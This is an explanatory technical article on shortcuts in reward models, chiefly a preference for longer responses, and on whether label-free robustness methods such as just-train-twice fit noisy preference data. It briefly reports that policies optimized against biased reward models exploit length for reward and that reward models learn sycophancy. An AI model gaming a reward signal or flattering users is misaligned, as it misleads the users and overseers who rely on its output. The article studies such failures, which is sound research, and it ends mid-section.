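# Group-robustness methods without group labels as a remedy for reward model shortcuts

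## Reward models, shortcuts and groups in preference data

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. Developers of language models train it on judgements by people or by other AI systems, then use it in place of those judges because it can score millions of responses, too many for a panel of annotators. The network often learns a cruder standard than the one behind the labels. In the best-known case, many reward models give the longer of two answers the higher score, whether or not it is better. Researchers call a feature used in this way, such as length, a shortcut.

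Group-robustness methods come from image and text classification, where shortcuts have been studied for longer. They divide the data into groups according to whether the shortcut points to the right label, and train for good performance in every group rather than on average. The early methods need someone to identify the shortcut and label it on each training example. Some later methods don't need these labels and instead use a first model's mistakes to infer which examples go against the shortcut. This is attractive for reward models because nobody has a full list of their shortcuts. But the methods rely on assumptions developed around image datasets, which may not hold for preference data.

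### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

The training data consist of preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the margin of the pair is

m = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

A positive margin means that the model ranks the two responses as the label does. Standard training uses a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the chosen response wins with probability σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any margin into a number between 0 and 1. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

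loss = −log σ(m).

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of +2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2. Its slope is −σ(−m), so a pair's weight in the parameter update is near 1 if the model gets the pair badly wrong and near 0 if it gets the pair comfortably right. Ordinary training, which the papers call empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all pairs.

The formula gives the same loss for a given margin, whether that margin comes from the chosen response being correct or from its being forty words longer. The formula also contains only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons therefore determine a reward only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt.

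The main use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, here called the policy, writes responses, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to raise their scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A simpler use is best-of-N sampling, where the system draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) adds two more uses, automated red-teaming (the search for prompts that make a model misbehave) and the filtering of training data. Most of these uses search for high scores, and the search finds whatever raises the score, whether or not it reflects quality.

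### Length as the running example

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label should measure. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) lists verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the shortcuts of reward models. For a linear model, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) splits the margin into a core part, from features that decide the preference, and a spurious part, from features that only correlate with it. The loss depends only on the sum of the two parts. If longer responses win more often than not, some weight on length lowers the average loss, and more pairs from the same source do not remove that weight.

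Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the longer response was preferred in three open datasets. They then trained a reward model on each dataset and correlated its scores with length across eight responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response chosen | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
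| WebGPT | human comparisons of long answers | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | upvotes on technical forums | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | a language model with prompts for better and worse answers | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The longer response is preferred 56 to 63% of the time, but the reward model's scores track length closely. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes this as amplification of a mild imbalance. On WebGPT, the trained model beats the rule "pick the longer one" by only six points.

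The imbalance by itself does not justify a strong preference for longer responses. Suppose a model's only input were which response is longer, and the longer one won in 60% of pairs. Its best margin in favour of the longer response would be log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and its average loss would fall only from 0.693 to 0.673. But the score can still correlate strongly with length, because even a small weight on length can account for most of the variation in the score if the model has learned little else that predicts the labels. The training records of Singhal and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well. The margin stayed near zero on most training pairs, and the model's strong predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer response.

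A weak preference in a reward model can badly distort a policy trained against it. In the WebGPT experiment, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the gain in reward remained.

### Groups for images and groups for pairs

The idea of a group comes from classification. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. The label is the kind of bird, waterbird or landbird, and the attribute is the background. Each of the four combinations of label and attribute is a group. Most waterbirds appear on water backgrounds, and 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

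After ordinary training, a network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the group where it did worst, which is called its worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is correlated with gender, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

Preference pairs need a change to this scheme. One could take as the label which response is better, the first or the second, and as the attribute which one is longer. That gives four combinations again. But the order of the two responses is arbitrary. Swapping them turns "the first is better and longer" into "the second is better and longer", while the two scores and the loss stay exactly as they were. The four combinations therefore collapse into two groups:

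- shortcut-aligned pairs, in which the chosen response is the longer one;
- shortcut-opposed pairs, in which the rejected response is the longer one.

Pairs of equal length belong to neither. For another shortcut, such as formatting or flattery, one replaces "longer" by "more formatted" or "more flattering".

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy this way on data from Anthropic in which 58% of pairs are shortcut-aligned. A reward model built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.7% on the aligned pairs and 56.9% on the opposed ones. With Gemma2-9B the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, so accuracy on pairs where length misleads was below the 50% expected by chance. The overall accuracies, 70.1% and 66.4%, don't show this difference. Overall accuracy can even rise as a model relies more on the shortcut, because most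 pairs are aligned. Ranking by length alone would score 100% on aligned pairs, 0% on opposed pairs and 58% overall.

In Waterbirds, the rarest group makes up about 1% of the training images, whereas shortcut-opposed pairs make up some 40% of preference data. Reward models fail on these pairs even though thousands of them appear in the training data, so scarcity can hardly be the main cause. A more likely cause is that quality is much harder to judge from a text than length is.

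### Group DRO and the missing labels

When every training example carries a group label, there is a direct remedy: group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO computes the average loss within each group and minimizes the largest of these averages:

minimize, over the model's parameters, the maximum over groups g of (average loss on g).

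With one shortcut in preference data, group DRO compares only two average losses. In the earlier example, the model's only input is which response is longer, and its margin is a on aligned pairs and −a on opposed pairs. The group losses are therefore −log σ(a) and −log σ(−a). The larger of them is smallest at a = 0, however many pairs each group contains. In this toy case group DRO removes the preference for length entirely, whereas ordinary training settles at a = 0.41.

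Group DRO is harder to use with large networks because they can fit every training example. Once the loss is near zero in all groups, there is no worst group left to improve. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but got no improvement on CelebA. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, with a small loss in average accuracy.

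Training with group labels requires one for every example. A program can assign length labels by counting words, so someone worried only about length hardly needs a label-free method. The case for such a method therefore depends on shortcuts other than length.

Reward models can have many shortcuts. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and found that biases related to length, sycophancy and expressions of uncertainty persist despite years of work on them. When a correct answer opened with a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Each additional binary shortcut doubles the number of groups, so ten shortcuts would produce 1,024 groups, many of them nearly empty.

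Labelling only the best-known shortcuts is also risky. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. Its responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these side effects appeared without the penalty.

Annotators cannot label a shortcut that nobody has identified. Fein and colleagues found two that earlier work had not described: the position of an answer, and the resemblance of a text to the style of particular language models. Other shortcuts are known but take a lot of work to label. To label a response as sycophantic, an annotator has to work out what the user believes and whether the response is slanted to agree with it, and Ye and colleagues note that such annotations are hard to acquire for preference data.

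A fixed label may also be the wrong thing to collect. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DynaCF* that shortcut risk is not a static property of a dataset or a surface feature. In their view, which pairs teach a shortcut depends on what the model currently relies on, and can change during training. For example, a longer chosen response does no harm if the model would still rank it first after its padding was removed.

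### How RM-Bench exposes a shortcut

Detecting a shortcut in a trained reward model requires test pairs in which style and substance vary separately. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides such pairs for 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, usually both from GPT-4o, so that overall writing quality doesn't indicate which is correct. For chat, the researchers prompted a model to insert factual errors into good answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed it.

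Each response then exists in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o rewrote it once as plain text with the same content and once as a short summary. In the chat domain the correct responses average 423, 351 and 40 tokens in these three styles. Three versions of the correct response against three of the incorrect one make nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

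- Easy: the correct response has the richer style, meaning longer or more formatted.
- Normal: both responses have the same style.
- Hard: the incorrect response has the richer style.

Easy thus consists of shortcut-aligned pairs and Hard of shortcut-opposed pairs, built from the same underlying answers. Ordinary preference data isn't matched this way, so the pairs in which the shorter response won may differ from the rest in other ways, for instance because the two responses are closer in quality.

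Suppose that content contributes q to the margin, and that the richer style adds s to the score of whichever response has it. The margin is q + s on an Easy pair, q on a Normal pair and q − s on a Hard pair. The model is right on Easy when q > −s and on Hard when q > s. Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy is therefore the share of pairs with q between −s and s, where style outweighs content. Without a style term there is no gap, even if the model cannot judge content and scores near 50% on all three splits, so the gap separates a shortcut from general weakness. The gap is only a rough indicator, because real scores may not be additive and a summary may drop the detail that made an answer wrong.

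The table below gives results for older reward models, two models trained in the ordinary way in 2026, and two from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used people and language models to filter preference data on a large scale.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | Liu and colleagues, *RM-Bench* |
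| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 | Liu and colleagues, *RM-Bench* |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 44.4 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 50.0 | Liu and colleagues, *DynaCF* |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 45.2 | Wang and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
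| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |

Four of these models judge reasonably well when the styles match, but their accuracy drops below 50% when the worse response has the richer style. SOLAR is instead biased against the richer style. The last two rows show that a large gap is avoidable, though shrinking it took 26 million curated pairs. However, Fein and colleagues tested five models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and found that several newer models score verbose answers to school mathematics problems too low. A concise wrong answer can therefore beat a long correct one, apparently because curation against a bias toward verbosity produced the opposite bias.

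### The argument for a label-free remedy

RM-Bench has group labels because its makers constructed the pairs. Training data have no such labels, and label-free methods try to get the effect of group DRO without them. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), a well-known example, trains a limited first model, then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong in a second round of training. The case for using this kind of method on reward models depends on five premises.

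1. A limited model learns the shortcut first. "Limited" can mean small, strongly regularized or stopped early. The inventors of just-train-twice had observed that such models fit the examples with an easy correlation and miss the examples without it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes this as a highly nontrivial condition that lacks a theoretical justification. It is plausible for length. For sycophancy, which a model can detect only by relating the response to the user's opinion, it is much less obvious.

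2. The limited model's mistakes are mostly shortcut-opposed pairs. The training records of Singhal and colleagues support this for confident mistakes, the overwhelming majority of which followed the length rule. But most margins in those records were close to zero, and a mistake by a hair's breadth is weak evidence of any shortcut.

3. Giving those pairs more weight makes the final model rely on quality. Liu and colleagues, in *Just Train Twice*, offer a version of this as a hope. Extra weight on opposed pairs does make length less useful for lowering the loss. It does not determine what the model will use instead, and another shortcut is one of the candidates.

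4. Someone can tune the procedure without group labels. How long to train the first model and how much weight to add are free choices, and bad choices can undo the benefit. In the original experiments a small validation set with group labels settled them, so the method was label-free in training only.

5. The shortcut is no part of quality. In Waterbirds this holds by construction, since the background has no bearing on which bird is in the picture. Length is different. Singhal and colleagues allow that it may be a legitimate feature, because a longer answer can be more informative, and Zhao and colleagues add that users sometimes ask for detail outright. When a user asks for a thorough explanation and the longer response gives one, its length is evidence of quality, and a reward model that has learned to ignore length loses that evidence.

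## Just-train-twice and learning from failure

Just-train-twice (JTT) consists of two ordinary training runs with a list of mistakes between them. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Just Train Twice*, describe it for classification, in three steps:

1. Train an identification model on the whole training set by ordinary training, and stop after T steps.
2. Run that model over the same training set and put every example it gets wrong into the error set E.
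3. Train a fresh model on the same data, multiplying the loss of each example in E by an upweight factor λ.

The second run therefore minimizes

λ × (sum of the losses in E) + (sum of the losses outside E).

The program trains on each error-set example λ times per pass over the data. With λ = 1, this is ordinary training.

The stopping point T matters because a large network eventually fits every training example, which leaves E empty. If training stops very early, the network has hardly learned anything, not even the shortcut. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first run lasted 40 to 60 epochs (passes over the data) and lower when it was shorter or longer.

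### Learning from failure and CVaR DRO

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) began with an experiment in which a correlated feature hurt accuracy only when it was easier to learn than the target. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit nearly always had its own colour, then trained a network to read the digit. On test images in which digit and colour were unrelated, the network scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for one trained without the correlation. When they reversed the task, making colour the target and the digit the possible shortcut, accuracy was 99.97%, against 100% without the correlation.

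The training curves also differed. When colour was the shortcut, the loss on shortcut-aligned images quickly fell to zero, while the loss on shortcut-opposed images rose at first and fell only later. Learning from failure (LfF) uses this order by training two networks together, one deliberately biased and one meant for use.

The biased network minimizes the generalized cross-entropy

(1 − p^q) / q,

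where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary loss, −log p. For larger q, the gradient on each example is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. At q = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.95 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.32 for one with p = 0.1. Examples that the network already gets right keep nearly all their influence and the others lose most of theirs, so an early lean toward the shortcut grows.

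The network meant for use minimizes the ordinary loss, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty:

W = (loss of the biased network) / (loss of the biased network + loss of the network meant for use).

W is close to 1 for an example that only the biased network gets badly wrong, and close to 0 for one that only the biased network gets right. W changes as both networks train, whereas JTT fixes its weights once.

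The amplification was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with the ordinary loss instead, the final accuracy on the coloured digits fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, about what a single network reaches with ordinary training. They attribute the drop to the biased network also learning something about the digits, which means its losses no longer separate the two kinds of image. JTT has no such amplification and relies on early stopping and strong regularization to keep the identification model from learning the real task.

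CVaR DRO is an older idea and uses a single model. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is a finance term for the average of the worst outcomes. The method picks a fraction α and minimizes the average loss over the α of training examples with the highest loss under the current model. If α is no larger than the share of the smallest group, this average is at least as high as the loss on any group, so minimizing it limits the loss on every group, even when the groups are unknown. Neither JTT nor LfF offers such a guarantee. But the highest-loss examples can be difficult for many reasons, and the selection changes at every step.

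### Results on images and text

In 2021 Liu and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both far smaller than current reward models. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "no" and "never" are correlated with contradiction. CivilComments consists of online comments whose toxicity is correlated with mentions of demographic groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

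| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on average, with 95% on CivilComments, 81% on CelebA, 75% on Waterbirds and only 48% on MultiNLI. The CivilComments result is less impressive because simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well as group DRO there. JTT lost 4.2 points of average accuracy compared with the best method on each dataset.

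Liu and colleagues tuned every method, including ordinary training, for worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) argues that the original papers often had plenty of minority examples for validation, which makes the methods look more robust than they would be in practice.

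### What the error set contained

JTT should work if the error set includes the group that ordinary training fails on. Liu and colleagues had group labels for the training data, so they could check this using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the worst group that is in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group.

| Dataset | Worst group's share of the training data | Recall | Precision |
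|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

The error set has high recall but low precision for the worst group. Even so, the worst group was about 16 times as common in the Waterbirds error set as in the training data. On MultiNLI it was only 2.2 times as common, and JTT also recovered the smallest part of the gap on that dataset.

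Surprisingly, most of the examples in the error set fit the shortcut. Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group was, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists the group sizes. Multiplying the two shows that about 53% of the Waterbirds error set were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer, while 27% were landbirds on water and 19% were waterbirds on land. On CelebA, about three quarters of the error set were blond women, who also fit the shortcut. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the waterbird and blond labels, because an undertrained network tends to predict the common label. Only 23% of the Waterbirds images show a waterbird, and 15% of the CelebA portraits show blond hair.

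These aligned examples contributed substantially to JTT's accuracy. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues also used the true group labels to upweight only the shortcut-opposed images, which is JTT's apparent aim. Worst-group accuracy was then 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, compared with 86.7% and 81.1% for JTT. Much of JTT's success on images thus came from correcting an imbalance between labels. Preference pairs have no rare label, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, so this part of the benefit cannot carry over.

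JTT seems to work through the proportions of the groups rather than any special value in the hard examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. It fell much more when they replaced aligned images with random aligned images, regardless of the kind of bird. Most aligned images show landbirds on land, so this second swap probably removed the extra weight on waterbirds.

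### Fixed and recomputed error sets

Liu and colleagues tested whether to update the error set as the final model improves. On Waterbirds, they recomputed it from the final model's own mistakes every K epochs, retuning the other settings for each K. Occasional updates did no harm, but frequent updates lost most of the gain from just-train-twice. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with K = 50 and 86.8% with K = 30, but 72.1% with K = 20 and 77.1% with K = 10.

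CVaR DRO recomputes its selection at every step, which Liu and colleagues suspect is why it did so poorly. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of the selected examples varied between 1% and 10% during training, compared with a steady 19% in JTT's error set. At some points the selection included only 20% of the worst group. On CelebA, where the worst group is blond men, their share of the selection was slightly higher than in JTT's error set, but the best α was so small that the selection included only 13% of them.

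### Later label-free methods

*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) points out that in any two-stage design, if the first stage fails, its errors pass into the second. Much of the later work has therefore tried to guess the groups more accurately.

In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, Han and Zou (2024) train a classifier for the shortcut itself. They train it so that its output predicts the label well in the training data but has a different relation to the label in a second dataset with a different mix of groups. In Waterbirds, the background meets both conditions, while the bird's shape meets only the first. They then use the inferred groups in JTT's upweighting step. This better group inference raised worst-group accuracy from 81.5% to 87.2% on CelebA, but only from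 83.8% to 84.1% on Waterbirds.

Another approach, XRM, removes the need to stop the first model at the right moment. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) describes XRM as training two networks on separate halves of the data and collecting each network's confident mistakes on the half it has not seen, and so cannot have memorized. The paper's own method repeatedly sorts the examples by whether the current model gets them right, and builds the resulting tree into the final classifier. It reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA without any group labels, even for validation.

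JTT did worse than ordinary training on two of the five datasets in their comparison. One consists of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions, and the other consists of handwritten digits with few 8s. On the digits, worst-group accuracy was 92.2% with JTT and 93.9% with ordinary training. All five datasets contain images, and Garg and colleagues leave language to future work.

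Some researchers no longer try to infer the groups. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) train most of the network in the ordinary way, then use a modest number of true group labels to retrain only the last layer with group DRO. Their reported results compare favourably with JTT's, but someone must identify the shortcut before the groups can be labelled.

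### JTT on preference pairs

For preference data, the error set is the set of training pairs with a negative margin:

E = {pairs with m < 0}.

The second run minimizes the same weighted sum as before, with −log σ(m) as the loss on each pair.

Suppose the longer response is the chosen one in 6,000 of 10,000 pairs. An identification model that has learned only "longer is better" gets those 6,000 right and the other 4,000 wrong. This is the best case for JTT, since the error set is exactly the set of pairs that oppose the shortcut, and only the upweight factor is left to choose.

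A factor of 1.5 makes the 4,000 opposed pairs count as 6,000, which balances the two groups. A final model whose only input was length would then learn a margin of 0, with no preference either way. A factor of 5 makes the opposed pairs count as 20,000 against 6,000, or 77% of the total weight. The best margin for the longer response becomes log(6,000/20,000), about −1.2. Ordinary training would have given +0.41, so a factor of 5 produces a preference for short responses about three times as strong as the original preference for long ones.

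Liu and colleagues chose much larger factors for their classification data: 100 for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 6 for each of the text datasets. In the length example, a factor of 6 would give the opposed pairs 80% of the weight and a factor of 100 would give them more than 98%.

Such factors could work on image data for two reasons. First, the imbalance was far greater. There were 19 waterbirds on water for each one on land and 16 blond women for each blond man, compared with 1.5 aligned pairs for each opposed pair here. Second, the error sets also contained many aligned examples, which received the extra weight too. The published group shares imply that even at a factor of 100, shortcut-opposed images held only about 39% of the weight on Waterbirds.

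A real identification model will not be as pure as the length-only one. Garg and colleagues prove a formula for this. Let ρ be the share of aligned examples, and let ε be the share of examples on which the model departs from the shortcut, assumed to be the same in both groups. The opposed examples then make up this share of the error set:

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, values they consider typical of Waterbirds, the share is 72%. With ρ = 0.6 and the same ε, it is 97%, because opposed pairs are much more common. Raising ε to 0.2 while keeping ρ at 0.6 lowers the share to 73%.

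An equal ε is doubtful for reward models, which usually learn something about quality along with length. Zhao and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B reward model, for example, preferred the shorter response on 19% of the aligned pairs and 57% of the opposed pairs. If an identification model did the same on the 10,000 training pairs, its error set would contain 1,724 opposed pairs and 1,158 aligned ones. Some of those aligned pairs would be hard to judge, and others would be mislabeled.

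| Identification model | Opposed pairs in the error set | Factor that balances the groups | Opposed share of weight at factor 1.5 | Opposed share of weight at factor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 100% | 1.5 | 50% | 77% |
| Right on 80.7% of aligned and 56.9% of opposed pairs | 60% | 4.5 | 42% | 51% |

A factor of 5 works badly in the first case but is nearly right in the second. The correct factor depends on how pure the error set is, which nobody can measure without group labels.

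The threshold at zero also causes a problem for pairs with margins close to zero, which were most of the pairs in the training records of Singhal and colleagues. With a factor of 5, JTT gives a pair with a margin of −0.05 five times the weight of a pair with a margin of +0.05, though the difference between them may be due only to the random seed. LfF gives these two pairs nearly equal weights, 0.51 and 0.49 if the other model's margin is 0.

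### LfF and CVaR DRO on preference pairs

LfF works on pairs once p is set to σ(m). In the length-only example with 6,000 and 4,000 pairs, generalized cross-entropy amplifies the bias by multiplying the biased model's optimal margin by 1/(1 − q). With q = 0.5, the margin for the longer response doubles from 0.41 to 0.81.

At the start of training, when the second model has a margin of 0 on every pair, the relative-difficulty weights are 0.35 for aligned pairs and 0.63 for opposed ones. The opposed pairs hold 55% of the total weight, which is close to balance. This method doesn't require choosing an upweight factor, but q plays the same role. At q = 0.9, the largest value that Liu and colleagues tried, the opposed pairs would start with 96% of the weight.

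The weights also do not correct themselves. As the second model begins to favour shorter responses, its loss falls on opposed pairs, which raises their W, and rises on aligned pairs, which lowers theirs. If the second model uses only length and each update treats the weights as fixed numbers, it ends up with a margin of about −0.66 for the longer response, even with q = 0.5. This preference for shorter responses is stronger than the preference for longer ones that ordinary training produces. The effect should be weaker in practice for a model that can also judge quality, because it has other ways to lower its loss, but the feedback would still be present.

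CVaR DRO selects the pairs with the lowest margins. In the length-only example, its objective has its minimum at a margin of 0 for any α up to 0.8, so in theory it removes the preference for length without careful tuning. But that minimum is hard to reach in training. With α = 0.4, the selection consists entirely of opposed pairs whenever the model favours longer responses even slightly. The update pushes the model toward shorter responses, and as soon as its preference for length crosses zero, the selection switches entirely to aligned pairs. This is a simple version of the swings that Liu and colleagues saw on Waterbirds.

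For length, *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes a more direct method, which splits the pairs by whether the chosen response is the shorter one and draws a balanced sample from the two parts. Even exact balancing does not reliably remove the length shortcut. On one of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, the correlation between reward and length was still 0.62 with length-balanced data. When a shortcut has not been identified, the developer doesn't know how many pairs the shortcut gets wrong or how many of those pairs the error set contains, and the right upweight factor depends on both numbers.

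## Label noise in the error set

Upweighting the error set makes sense if its pairs are correctly labeled and the shortcut favors the rejected response. But a pair can also end up in the error set because its label is wrong, and preference labels are noisy enough for this to matter. Giving such a pair extra weight makes the final model worse.

### Four causes of a high loss

A pair can have a high loss for at least four reasons:

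- The pair opposes the shortcut. The shorter response is better and the annotator chose it, but the model prefers the longer one.
- The label is wrong. The annotator misread a response, hurried or clicked the wrong button.
- Annotators reasonably differ. One wants a brief answer and another a full one, so neither label is an error.
- Quality is hard to judge. One response is better, perhaps because the other hides a mistake in a long derivation, but neither the annotator nor the model can reliably tell.

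Extra weight suits correctly labelled opposed pairs in the error set, but wrong labels need to be corrected or dropped. When annotators disagree about a pair, the reward model should learn roughly how they split. A more careful label would help more than extra weight if the quality of the responses is hard to judge.

The loss depends only on the margin, so it does not distinguish between these causes. If the identification model uses only which response is longer, every pair in which the annotator chose the shorter response has the same loss. The problem remains if the model also scores quality. Suppose the better response gets 1 point for quality and the longer response gets 2 points for length. The last column below gives the probability that the model assigns to the response it scores higher.

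| Pair | Margin | Loss | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response better, correct label | +3 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Shorter response better, correct label | −1 | 1.31 | 73% |
| Longer response better, wrong label | −3 | 3.05 | 95% |
| Shorter response better, wrong label | +1 | 0.31 | 73% |
| Equally good, annotator chose the shorter | −2 | 2.13 | 88% |
| Shorter response better, but the model cannot tell | −2 | 2.13 | 88% |

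Four of these pairs have a negative margin and enter the error set. The pair that JTT is meant to find, in which the better response is shorter and the label is correct, has the lowest loss of the four. The mislabelled pair has the highest, because its label contradicts both quality and length. Keeping only the pairs with the highest loss would therefore discard the useful pairs first. LfF has the same problem. If its second model starts at a margin of 0, the mislabelled pair gets a weight of 0.81 and the useful one 0.65.

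*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Lee et al., 2022) proves that, for a linear model with binary features, labels are wrong more often among high-loss examples than in the data as a whole. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (Ahn and Yun, 2022) finds a similar problem in trained image networks, where the scores that JTT and LfF use did not separate correctly labelled opposed images from mislabelled aligned ones.

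### How noisy preference labels are

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites two agreement rates. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If two annotators make independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement implies that each is wrong about 25% of the time, and 73% implies about 16%. This calculation counts every reasonable difference of opinion as an error.

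Close comparisons alone can produce many wrong labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response wins 38% of the time when the true rewards differ by 0.5. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), this randomness was the only source of error, yet 33.6% of 300,000 labels contradicted the true rewards.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the label noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that uses a model's predictions to flag labels that are probably wrong.

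| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

The two high figures are probably overestimates. Pan and colleagues score each response on its own, but HH-RLHF and SHP record comparisons, and whether an annotator chose a response depends on the alternative. A flagged label may also be correct. A detector that relied on length alone would flag every shortcut-opposed pair, about 42% of the Anthropic data that Zhao and colleagues used. Wang, Zheng and colleagues got a lower figure for HH-RLHF when they trained ten reward models on it and found that the average margin was negative for about 25% of the pairs.

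The image benchmarks have much more reliable labels, since whether a photograph shows a waterbird is a matter of fact. Oh and colleagues treat the original labels of Waterbirds and CelebA as clean, though they don't measure the remaining error rate. They also cite a study that found error rates of up to 40% in image datasets labelled by people. But JTT and LfF became known for their results on data where label noise was a minor concern.

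### A worked example with flipped labels

Suppose the longer response is truly better in two thirds of 10,000 pairs, and random errors then flip 20% of the labels. The longer response is then labeled as chosen in 6,000 pairs, the same 60% as in the earlier length example. An identification model that has learned only length gets the other 4,000 wrong.

| Pairs | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Share flipped |
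|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response chosen | 5,333 | 667 | 11% |
| Shorter response chosen (the error set) | 2,667 | 1,333 | 33% |
| All pairs | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |

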